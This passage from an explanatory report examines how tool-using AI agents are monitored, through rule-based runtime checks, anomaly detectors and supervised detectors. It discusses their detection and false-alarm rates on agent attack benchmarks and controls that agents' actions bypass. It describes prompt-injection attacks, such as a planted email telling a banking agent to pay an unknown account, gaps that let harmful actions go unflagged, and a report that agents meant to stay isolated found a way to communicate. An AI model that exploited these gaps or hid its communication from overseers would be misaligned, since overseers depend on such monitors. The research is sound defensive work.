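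Most of the 20,480 sets that pass are probably harmless, and many would never come up in practice. They include the empty set, all 15 single permissions, and sets such as `jira_read` with `confluence_read`, which only lets an agent read tickets and the wiki. The count includes every set that matches no rule, whether or not it is dangerous. It also does not account for the order of the calls, their arguments or the flow of data.

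### Five broad rules against recorded attacks

If a rule's reach is limited by the categories it names, broad categories should catch many attacks that nobody described individually, and most missed attacks should fall outside those categories. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote five generic rules and replayed them on recorded attacks from existing benchmarks, which means they ran the rules over the recorded traces to see what would have been flagged, without running the agent.

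Each rule covers one category of risky action. The software assigns a tool to a category if the tool's name contains a listed word.

| Category | Some of the listed words |
| --- | --- |
| Destroying something | `delete`, `cancel`, `purge` |
| Removing a protection | `disable`, `unlock`, `bypass` |
| Paying or committing money | `send_money`, `transfer`, `purchase` |
| Sending data out | `send_email`, `share`, `upload` |
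| Operating or reconfiguring something | `set_`, `execute`, `install` |

All five are sequence rules of the same form:

flag call a if a is in the category and no approval comes before it in the session

The first benchmark, STAC, contains 483 recorded chains of tool calls whose individual steps look harmless until the last one completes the attack. The rules flagged the final step in 347 chains, or 71.8%. Four monitoring programs, one using a mathematically verified algorithm, flagged the same 347. The 136 misses therefore did not come from a fault in one program's logic, but all four programs used the same categorised record, so a mistake in it would have affected them all.

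Kekatos and colleagues attribute all 136 misses to final actions outside the five categories, such as editing a spam rule, changing a calendar or appending text to an existing file. Their own worked example is an exception. In chain 395, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes the record. Deletion is in the first category, but the software counted the confirmation call as an approval, so no rule fired. Only 6 of the 483 chains contain a call that the software recognised as an approval, so at least 130 of the misses must have ended in an action that the software had assigned to no category.

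Some of those actions might belong in one of the five categories under a better word list. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by labelling 54 tool names by hand and replaying the rules with the corrected labels. Detection on STAC rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%. The hand labels covered only some of the tools, but the small change suggests that most of the missed actions were of a kind the five rules didn't include.

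A detection rate of 72% is far above Holm's 17%, and these rules did not describe the attacks one by one. The researchers fixed the word lists before measuring any outcomes, but entries as specific as `add_user_autodelete` and `trafficlight` suggest that whoever compiled the lists knew something about the tools in the benchmarks. That knowledge may have raised the detection rate, so a company that writes rules for tools it has never seen might do worse.

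STAC contains only attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how often the rules flag harmless work. Kekatos and colleagues measured this on recorded AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o with no defence in place. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false positive rate of 29.3%. The false positive estimate is imprecise because there were so few harmless runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%.

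The averages conceal large differences between the four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The rules caught almost every banking attack, but they also flagged nearly four-fifths of the harmless banking runs, because banking agents routinely pay people. In the travel tasks, few actions sent money or data, so the rules rarely fired and missed most of the attacks.

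Some of the detections may also be accidental. Kekatos and colleagues counted an attack as detected if any rule fired during the run, and each run also included the user's own task. The rules flagged 938 of the 4,749 runs in which the attack failed, about a fifth. Failed attempts may have triggered some of those alarms, but the user's own payments and emails probably triggered others. In a run where the attack succeeded, an alarm triggered by the user's own task would count as a detection.

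Mistakes in the categories also caused misses. The first version of the word list included `ack`, short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The letters also occur in "Slack", so the software treated calls such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals, and each one switched off every rule for the rest of the session. Kekatos and colleagues found 595 such calls. They corrected this error and another that confused viewing transactions with making them. Without any change to the five rules, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and the false positive rate fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

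The rules did worst on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harm in the text itself, such as bad advice, misinformation or disclosure of private information. An agent that gives dangerous medical advice in its reply may not have made any risky tool calls, so a rule about tool calls has nothing to match.

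### What missing approvals do to the figures

All five rules depend on whether an approval came first, but none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o contains an approval. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message with the task and the agent then works alone, so the user cannot approve specific steps and better software for reading the traces would not find any approvals.

The second half of each rule, "no approval comes before it", was therefore true every time, so on these runs a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. The 70.1% and 29.3% measure how well a list of risky actions separates attacks from harmless runs, and are little evidence of how well a rule about combinations would do. STAC has nearly the same problem. Kekatos and colleagues searched both the tool names and the users' messages for permission, and found it before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains.

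Where users do approve payments and deletions, the false positive rate would probably be lower, because the approvals would clear many legitimate actions. Detection could also fall, because a user might approve a harmful step without understanding it, or the software might mistake another call for an approval, as in chain 395. Recorded runs without approvals cannot show how large either effect would be.

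Approvals are common in other settings. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail conversations in which company policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure a detection rate. Kekatos and colleagues propose extra trace fields to fill such gaps and suggest a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

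For now they regard the five generic rules as a way to select runs for human review. A rule set that stopped 29% of harmless sessions would be hard to use, even if the true figure with approvals were half that.

### Tying the payment rule to known payees

Some recorded traces do contain history that a more precise rule can use. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, the transaction history includes the supplier's account and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, an instruction planted in an email tells the agent to pay an account that appears only in that email. The runs differ in where the account number came from.

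They therefore replaced the general payment rule with this one:

flag a transfer to payee p if p has not appeared earlier in the session as a sender or recipient in the account data

On its own, the payment rule reduced the false positive rate on banking tasks from 44.0% to 24.0% and detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for office tasks, which flags email only if the recipient has not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar, reduced false positives from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

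The banking result rests on only 25 harmless runs, of which the old rule flagged 11 and the new one 6. The median drop across the 22 models in AgentDojo's records was 8 percentage points, which suggests that this drop of 20 points is unusually large. Kekatos and colleagues report a tiny p-value for the reduction when they pool the models, but this adds little because the new rule flags only transfers that the old one would also have flagged, so it can never add false positives.

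The gain also shrinks when the other rules are running. With both refinements added to the full set of five rules, the false positive rate over all four groups of tasks fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many harmless runs still set off another rule. Detection hardly changed, going from 69.9% to 69.4%, so on these figures the refinements are worth having.

Refining a rule also changes what can get through. The general rule raised an alarm for every unapproved payment. The refined rule allows any payment to a known payee, so an agent can pay a regular supplier twice, or pay ten times the amount on the invoice, without raising an alarm. A narrower rule raises fewer false alarms because it flags fewer actions, but some harmful sessions will consist entirely of actions it no longer flags.

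### A leaked key without an attacker

Someone designed the attacks in these benchmarks, but an agent can also put together a harmful combination while doing what its user asked. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project on GitHub. The file contains an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The agent copies the file and publishes everything, including the key. Adam, Lu and colleagues observed this with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

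Both steps are routine for a coding agent. A rule against copying a configuration file and then publishing the project would prevent this leak, but it would also block publishing when the copied file contains only a debugging setting. Adam and colleagues tested one version with the key and one with only the debugging setting. A sandbox with one fixed policy allowed both, so the key leaked. Cutting off the network would have stopped the leak, but it would also have made publishing impossible.

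The harmless and harmful sessions use the same tools in the same order, and only the contents of the file differ. To distinguish them, a rule needs a category for files that contain secrets, and the software needs a reliable way to recognise such files. Adam and colleagues handle this with a separate policy for each tool call. When the copied file contains a key, their system can hide that file from the publishing command, which still publishes the rest of the project.

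Their prototype made the right decision in all six cases they tried, a harmless and a harmful version of each of three scenarios. But it received the right policy from what the paper calls an oracle, a stand-in for a person or model that already knows what is sensitive. The test therefore shows that software can enforce such a distinction once someone has drawn it, but not that anyone would have noticed the key in time.

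In another scenario, Adam and colleagues modified a file-writing tool so that it also sent usage data to an outside server, which its description did not mention. This imitated a recent leak in the agent software OpenClaw. An enforcement point that categorises calls by tool name will record this call as writing a file, so a rule about outside communication will not fire. The researchers' system analysed the tool's code, found the network connection, and blocked the call when the developer was working on confidential code.

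### Actions that never reach the enforcement point

People who write rules also make assumptions about what agents can do, and those assumptions can be wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

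Rules also miss actions that bypass the enforcement point. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) compares 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect with eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. By the paper's analysis, 5 of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement that places its controls outside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

They then ran 15 test actions under each arrangement and compared the controls' records with an independent record from the kernel. Even with two controls combined, 8 of the 15 actions took effect without any check. A control in the kernel should in principle cover at least 13 of the 15 paths, but the one they tested also left 8 actions unchecked.

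Toyoda and colleagues chose the test actions to exercise different paths, so 8 in 15 is not an estimate of the share of actions that go unchecked in ordinary use. The tests covered only 4 of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. An action counted as checked if a control evaluated it, even if the verdict was wrong.

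## How statistical anomaly detection works

Statistical anomaly detection judges recorded behaviour by how unusual it is, so it does not depend on anyone having listed a harmful combination of actions. It still cannot flag an action that leaves no record.

### Baseline, score and threshold

A statistical anomaly detector has three parts. The baseline is a statistical description of usual behaviour, estimated from recorded sessions. The score measures how improbable a new call or session is under the baseline. The threshold is the score above which the software raises an alarm.

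People building an anomaly detector have to decide what to measure. A baseline of normal behavior might cover which tools an agent calls, in what order, with what arguments or at what time of day, and it might describe one agent or a whole department. If the baseline covers only tool names, the detector cannot flag an unusual recipient.

People who build a detector also have to decide where its records of normal behaviour come from. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, recorded programs in staged runs that covered as many normal uses as possible, and also while people used them for real work. Staged runs can include legitimate uses that come up once a year, and the people who stage them know they are harmless. Live records show how often each use occurs, but they may omit rare uses and may contain an attack that nobody noticed.

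A common score is surprise:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the call under the baseline)

The unit of surprise is the bit. A call with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit, so a call with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits.

### What usually follows a database query

Suppose TechCorp has dropped its two combination rules and wants to know which calls are unusual after `database_read`. It has records of 1,000 cases in which an agent queried the database and then made another call. The next call was `export_file` 700 times, `slack_write` 290 times and `code_execute` 10 times. If each of the 15 permissions counts as one tool, the other 12 never came next.

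If TechCorp used these shares directly as probabilities, each of the 12 would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 1,000 cases. Add-one smoothing avoids it by adding one imaginary case for every tool:

P(next call is x) = (number of times x came next + 1) / (1,000 + 15)

| Next call | Times recorded | Estimated probability | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
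| `export_file` | 700 | 69.1% | 0.53 bits |
| `slack_write` | 290 | 28.7% | 1.8 bits |
| `code_execute` | 10 | 1.1% | 6.5 bits |
| `email_send_external` | 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |
| `jira_write` | 0 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

With a threshold of 8 bits, the detector flags the outside email even though TechCorp no longer has a rule about email. The method's main attraction is that it would flag the first use of any of the 12 tools after a database query, including routes that nobody at TechCorp had considered.

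The detector also flags `jira_write`, with the same score. An agent that looks up overdue renewals and opens a ticket about them is doing something useful for the first time, but nothing in the baseline distinguishes that from a leak. An agent that exports the whole customer table for a thief scores only 0.53 bits, because exporting a file is the most common action after a query.

Which calls a threshold flags depends on the baseline. Eight bits correspond to a probability of 1 in 256, so with these 1,000 cases the detector flags any call that came next fewer than three times. If TechCorp had only 100 cases in the same proportions, a never-seen call would have a surprise of 6.8 bits, so the detector would never flag anything. If TechCorp kept the 1,000 cases and lowered the threshold to 6, the detector would also flag `code_execute`, which agents used in 1% of the recorded cases.

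In this simple form, the detector works like an allowlist of three calls that may follow `database_read`. But somebody who writes an allowlist has judged each entry acceptable, whereas the baseline includes `export_file` only because agents have often used it. If agents have been exporting more data than they should, the detector will treat those exports as normal.

### Scoring whole sessions and text

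A session contains many calls, so the software has to combine their scores, which it could do by taking the highest or the average. Nine exports at 0.53 bits each and one outside email at 10.0 bits average about 1.5 bits per call, which is lower than the score of a single Slack message. Averaging can therefore hide one very unusual call in a long session. Using the highest score avoids this problem, but the detector then has more chances to raise a false alarm as sessions get longer.

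A baseline can also cover text describing an agent's actions. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) describes a detector for human employees that uses a language model as its baseline. The researchers converted each employee's day in simulated activity logs into text and fine-tuned the model on the days of harmless users. A new day scores higher the less well the model predicts its tokens, or pieces of text, on average. The researchers caution that a high score is not by definition a sign of malicious intent.

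*CENTRY* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical medical assistant that usually answers questions about drug interactions cautiously, for example by citing a source or recommending a clinician's review. Its baseline assigns a 4% probability to a highly confident answer with no source and no referral. The surprise of such an answer is 3.22 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.04), which exceeds the threshold of 2.50, so the software raises an alarm. But if the 4% is accurate, one in 25 ordinary questions will produce the same alarm. How many of those alarms a company can tolerate depends partly on how rare real harm is.

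### From user profiles to system calls

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning set out a general design for anomaly detection in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). The software keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new entries in the activity log with that profile, reports anything abnormal and updates the profile as needed. The design did not depend on the type of intrusion. If somebody logs in with a stolen password and works differently from the account's owner, the software can report the difference without any description of what thieves do.

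In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of people. Programs use system calls to request actions from the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. A privileged program such as a mail server has a narrower and more stable range of behaviour than a person, so an unusual sequence of system calls is more informative than unusual behaviour by a person.

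Their baseline is a database of which calls follow which within a short window. Suppose a normal run consists of these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

With a window that reaches three calls ahead, the software records which calls came one, two and three places after each call. Suppose a new run has `open` in the fourth position instead of `mmap`. Four of its pairs are missing from the database. For example, `open` never came directly before another `open` in the normal run. A run of length L with a reach of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the score is 4/18, or 22%.

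This score ignores frequency, so a pair that occurred once counts as fully normal. Forrest and colleagues suggested using expected frequencies in later work, and the example of calls after `database_read` is a simple version of that idea.

They built a baseline for the mail program sendmail from 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. They then scored traces of attacks and of an accidental forwarding loop, in which two addresses kept sending each other the same mail. These are the results for their longest sequences, of 11 calls:

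| Sendmail trace | Mismatches |
| --- | --- |
| Attack that appends text to a protected file | 5.2% |
| Attack through the error log, four traces | 1.7% to 5.3% |
| Attack through the "decode" mail address | 0.3% |
| Accidental forwarding loop | 2.3% |

The baseline contained no attacks, and every attack produced some mismatches. But the forwarding loop scored higher than the decode attack and one of the error-log traces. Any threshold low enough to catch all the attacks would also have flagged the loop. This shows that the score does not measure malice, though an administrator would probably want to know about the loop anyway, since it can slow the computers down.

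Forrest and colleagues did not choose a threshold, and their test was too limited to estimate a false positive rate. Whenever a normal message produced a mismatch, they added it to the database, which guaranteed that these messages ended up with no mismatches. They had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. They expected the method to miss attacks that use only normal sequences of calls, such as when an intruder works through another user's account.

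### Removing every description of harm

Statistical anomaly detection differs from other methods because it can still raise an alarm after everything in the system that describes or labels a harm is deleted. If TechCorp deletes its two forbidden pairs, its combination filter will never raise an alarm. The detector built from 1,000 database queries contains no descriptions or labels of harm to delete, and it will still flag the outside email.

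The test also separates anomaly detectors from supervised detectors, which are models trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. People often group the two together because nobody writes rules for either. But a supervised detector needs the harmful examples to learn the difference. It may recognise a harm that differs from its examples in wording or in the tool involved. To find out how far this extends, researchers have to leave some kinds of harm out of the training data and test on those.

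| | Named-combination rule | Statistical anomaly detector | Supervised detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people must supply beforehand | A description of the forbidden combination | Records of usual behaviour, a choice of what to measure, and a threshold | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless sessions |
| What an alarm is evidence of | The session contains the listed combination | The behaviour is rare in the records | The session resembles the harmful examples |
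| What makes it go out of date | New tools, changes to existing tools, and new routes to harm | Changes in legitimate work, in the tools, or in the AI model behind the agent | New kinds of harm, and changes in what harmless sessions look like |

None of these alarms proves harm, but when a rule fires, a reviewer at least knows which combination to examine and why somebody thought it dangerous. After an anomaly alarm, the reviewer has to work out whether anything is wrong at all.

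System changes also affect the two methods differently. If TechCorp replaces the model behind its agents and the new one tends to call tools in a different order, the combination rules will work as before, but the detector may flag most sessions until TechCorp collects new records. If TechCorp adds a new outside messaging tool, the old rules won't include it, but a baseline that counts calls will assign its first use a high surprise score.

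Some learned detectors handle new tools less predictably. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small neural network that reads a session as a sequence of tools, with one shared symbol for all unknown tools. None of its training sessions contained an unknown tool, so training never adjusted the numbers that represent that symbol, and the network's response to a new tool is partly arbitrary.

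### Products that list their anomalies

In some products, "anomaly" means something closer to a rule. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a product that monitors companies' agents, tells administrators to add at least one rule under the heading "Anomalies to Detect". The built-in types are leaks of personal information, privilege escalation (gaining powers beyond those granted) and prompt injection. Administrators can also add a custom type, which does nothing until they write a description of what to detect. According to the documentation, with no rules added the policy "forwards every request and detects nothing".

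The settings include an evaluation prompt, which suggests that a language model compares the traffic with each description. If so, the product may detect a leak in unfamiliar wording that an exact rule would miss. But none of the three built-in types covers an agent that deletes the wrong database table while acting within its permissions.

The Scarab Project's *Anomaly Detection*, documentation for software that runs agents, describes a detector made of four written rules. They cover too many tool calls in a short time, repeated refusals of access, repeated blocks by the operating system, and misuse of secrets. The fourth rule includes a canary token, a fake secret that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If its value appears in a tool's output, the software raises an alarm. This rule can catch a leak by a route that nobody described, as long as the fake secret leaks too.

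The limit on tool calls is a harder case for the test. "More than N calls in M seconds" describes a quantity and doesn't mention a harm, so it could arguably survive the deletion. But a person chooses N, and the software doesn't estimate it from records. With a limit of 60 calls a minute, an agent that normally makes 3 could jump to 50 without triggering an alarm, while one that normally makes 80 would trigger alarms all day. If the software set N from each agent's own history, such as at a level the agent exceeded in only one recorded minute in a thousand, the rule would become an anomaly detector with a baseline for one quantity.

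These rules may be good, and counting refusals is a sensible way to notice an agent that keeps trying things it isn't allowed to do. But such a feature mostly adds more rules to the ones a company already has, even if the company bought it to cover harms outside those rules.

### Learning from normal traces alone

Researchers have also built detectors for agent traces that do pass the test. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds its baseline from normal traces only. One of its examples is a clinic agent that looks up a patient's symptoms, gets a list of recommended departments and fetches a checklist from each.

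TraceAegis first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which they appear in normal traces. It then splits each trace into short units. For example, a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress might need checklists from orthopaedics and psychiatry. TraceAegis splits the trace for that patient into two units, one ending in each department, so it doesn't matter which checklist the agent fetches first. Finally, a language model summarises the circumstances in which each unit occurred, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics.

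A new trace fails if it contains a unit that the baseline lacks, or a familiar unit in circumstances that do not fit, for example when a patient with foot pain is sent to the ear, nose and throat clinic. As in the sendmail work, one earlier occurrence can make a sequence normal, and the method has no probability to compare with a threshold.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on simulated traces from the clinic agent and from a company purchasing agent. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal ones were malicious sequences that do not occur in normal work, such as using file tools to search for sensitive files. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The results depended heavily on which language model did the summarising and comparing:

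| Language model | Clinic: abnormal traces flagged | Clinic: harmless traces flagged | Purchasing: abnormal traces flagged | Purchasing: harmless traces flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 3% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97% | 8% | 93% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93% | 36% | 71% | 22% |

The percentages for harmless traces are false positive rates estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which imply that the test used about 300 harmless traces for each agent.

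On the purchasing tasks, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every language model tested. Of the 150 familiar but illogical traces, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma. It makes sense that unfamiliar sequences were easier to catch, because software can look up whether a sequence has occurred before, while deciding whether a purchase belongs to the right department requires judgement.

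The baseline contained no harmful traces, so every harm in the test was of a kind absent from training. This is the right design for measuring how well a detector catches unanticipated harm. The test still favours TraceAegis, because the same researchers designed the detector and the abnormal traces, and the two kinds of abnormal trace match its two checks. The agents also follow narrow workflows. An office agent that combines its tools differently for each request would produce many new but harmless sequences, and TraceAegis would probably flag a larger share of its harmless traces.

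In a test outside the simulated traces, a technology company's internal security testers interfered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis flagged 132 of the 140 altered sequences. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before running the check that was supposed to come first. The researchers give no false positive rate for this test, so it is hard to judge how useful TraceAegis's alarms would have been to the people reading them.

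*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* describes two other systems that have faced partial tests of this kind. Skynet also learns from harmless traces, and its developers tested it on unseen types of anomaly. However, the different classes of traces came from different sources, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the source. Praetor's developers tested how it handled unfamiliar tools by replacing 20% of the tools, but only in harmless traffic. That test measures false alarms on new tools, but not whether Praetor would catch an attack that uses one.

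### Learning from labelled faults and attacks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "anomaly" in *TrajAD* to mean a fault in how an agent works. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether a run is faulty and to identify the first faulty step, so that the agent could retry from there. To make examples, they took good runs, altered a step and had another model continue from the altered version. This gave them 63,484 runs, half faulty. The faults were of three types: failing the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished.

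On runs held back from training, TrajAD scored 81.8% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. The same model without the special training scored 70.4%. The training improved fault location much more, raising the share of faults located correctly from 5.5% to 53.8%.

The researchers also trained a version on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks and tested it on a new domain, in which an agent acts in a physical environment. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, close to the 83.8% of a version also trained on that domain. The gap was larger for locating the fault, where the first version scored 38.3% and the second 52.5%.

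This is good evidence that TrajAD can recognise known types of fault in a new domain. But the new domain contained the same three types of fault, so the result is no evidence about whether TrajAD can detect new kinds of harm. These faults are also mostly failures to do the job well. An agent that follows a planted instruction and emails the customer table to a thief in the fewest possible steps may show none of them.

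*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) studies supervised detectors for attacks. The main dataset contains 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which someone altered the arguments an agent sent to its tools, the tools' responses, or both. The detectors classify a session after it ends, so they can support an investigation but cannot stop the attack.

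Zavrak's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector that received only the tool names and two simple numbers about each call scored 0.64. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector scored 0.917, and a simpler method based on decision trees scored 0.975. At its standard setting, the tree-based method caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the harmless sessions.

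The poor result without text also matters for anomaly detection, because these attacks mostly change what the agent sends and receives rather than which tools it calls. A baseline of tool names, like the one for calls after `database_read`, would probably do badly at detecting them for the same reason that it fails to flag an export of stolen data.

Zavrak also found that an ordinary way of testing makes detectors look much better than they are. If sessions from the same task appear in both the training and test data, a detector can learn which tools each task uses and recognise the task instead of the attack. This overlap raised the AUROC from 0.640 to 0.898 for a detector using tool names and the two numbers. The better figures above come from tests in which no task appeared in both sets.

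Even those figures may be too high, because the harmless sessions came from eight language models but all the attacked sessions came from one. A detector that reads the text may have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak checked that the tool names and numbers did not identify the model, but could not rule this out for the text. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784.

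In a comparison of earlier work, Zavrak lists TraceAegis as supervised because it needs labelled traces for each kind of work. But the traces in its baseline are all normal, so unlike Zavrak's detectors, TraceAegis can raise an alert without any example of harm. One experiment came closer to anomaly detection by training a detector on harmless sessions alone before training it on labelled attacks. The first stage gave no reliable advantage. With only 5% of the labels, the AUROC was 0.556 with that stage and 0.707 without it.

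Zavrak tested the detector on tasks left out of its training, but not on new types of attack, so the study does not measure how well the detector catches new kinds of harm. Even on known types, its performance could be uneven. In one test run, it caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that altered the arguments alone, although it had trained on examples of both.

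## What anomaly detection misses and what its alarms cost

A detector can catch most harmful sessions, rarely flag a harmless one, and still raise alarms that are nearly all false. Harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so flagging even a small fraction of the harmless ones can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

### Nine real alarms among 1,009

Suppose TechCorp's agents run 100,000 sessions in a quarter, and 10 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000. TechCorp's detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 9 alarms for harmful sessions and about 1,000 for harmless ones (1% of 99,990), so only 9 of its roughly 1,009 alarms are correct.

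Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, d the share of harmful sessions that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate:

P(harmful | alarm) = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

With b = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.89%. For half the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal:

f = (d × b) / (1 − b) = 0.00009 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.009%

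The false positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 111. Better detection would help very little by comparison, because even if the detector caught all 10 harmful sessions, only 10 of 1,010 alarms would be real.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this arithmetic to a small computer installation. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false.

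The result depends heavily on the base rate, and companies rarely know theirs. With the same detector and 100,000 sessions, the figures are:

| Harmful sessions | Alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,890 | 900 | 47.6% |

It also matters whether the false positive rate is per session or per call. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, independently of one another, will flag at least one call in about 18% of harmless 20-call sessions.

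The detector is still useful, because it lets reviewers find 9 of the 10 harmful sessions by reading 1,009 sessions instead of 100,000. An alarm raises the probability that a session is harmful from 0.01% to 0.89%. But reading those 1,009 sessions takes 84 hours at five minutes each, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

### False alarms measured on agent data

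Most published measurements on agents come from supervised detectors, so they don't estimate how often a statistical anomaly detector would err, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test samples. The researchers then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks made up 2% of sessions. One simple detector with a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

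The false alarm rate also depended on the kind of harmless session. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those designed to look suspicious. A company whose agents do a lot of security testing or bulk data transfer would probably see a rate closer to 39%.

The best reported figures come from *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). Its supervised detector flagged 2.9% of the suspicious-looking harmless sessions and none of 218 sessions in which the agent had read a planted instruction and ignored it. But zero in 218 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. The data were also synthetic and came from one generator, a limit Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge. At the other extreme, Zavrak mentions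 a supervised detector with a reported false positive rate of 66.7%.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, published in October, re-evaluated fifteen prompt-injection detectors. These are also supervised detectors. They do not score an agent's behaviour at all, but screen the text that a tool returns before the agent reads it. To get text that was certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no language model involved and no attacks planted. These are the results for five of the detectors at their default settings:

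| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a flagged output | τ-bench outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The middle column shows what a user would notice, because a single flagged output can stop a task. PIGuard, for example, flagged a message confirming a password change and gave it the highest possible score, 1.00.

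False positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on the agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged only 1.2% of business emails. Detectors' rankings by false positives largely carried over from one agent benchmark to the other, but their rankings by attacks caught did not. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard, which had been trained on examples from BIPIA, caught 95% of the attacks in that benchmark but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. A company that runs a detector on its own harmless tool outputs can therefore learn a lot about false alarms, but much less about which attacks the detector would catch.

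### Where unusual and harmful come apart

Unusual behaviour is often not a good sign of harm, and the base-rate problem would arise even if it were. A lower false positive rate on last month's sessions would not fix the following four failures.

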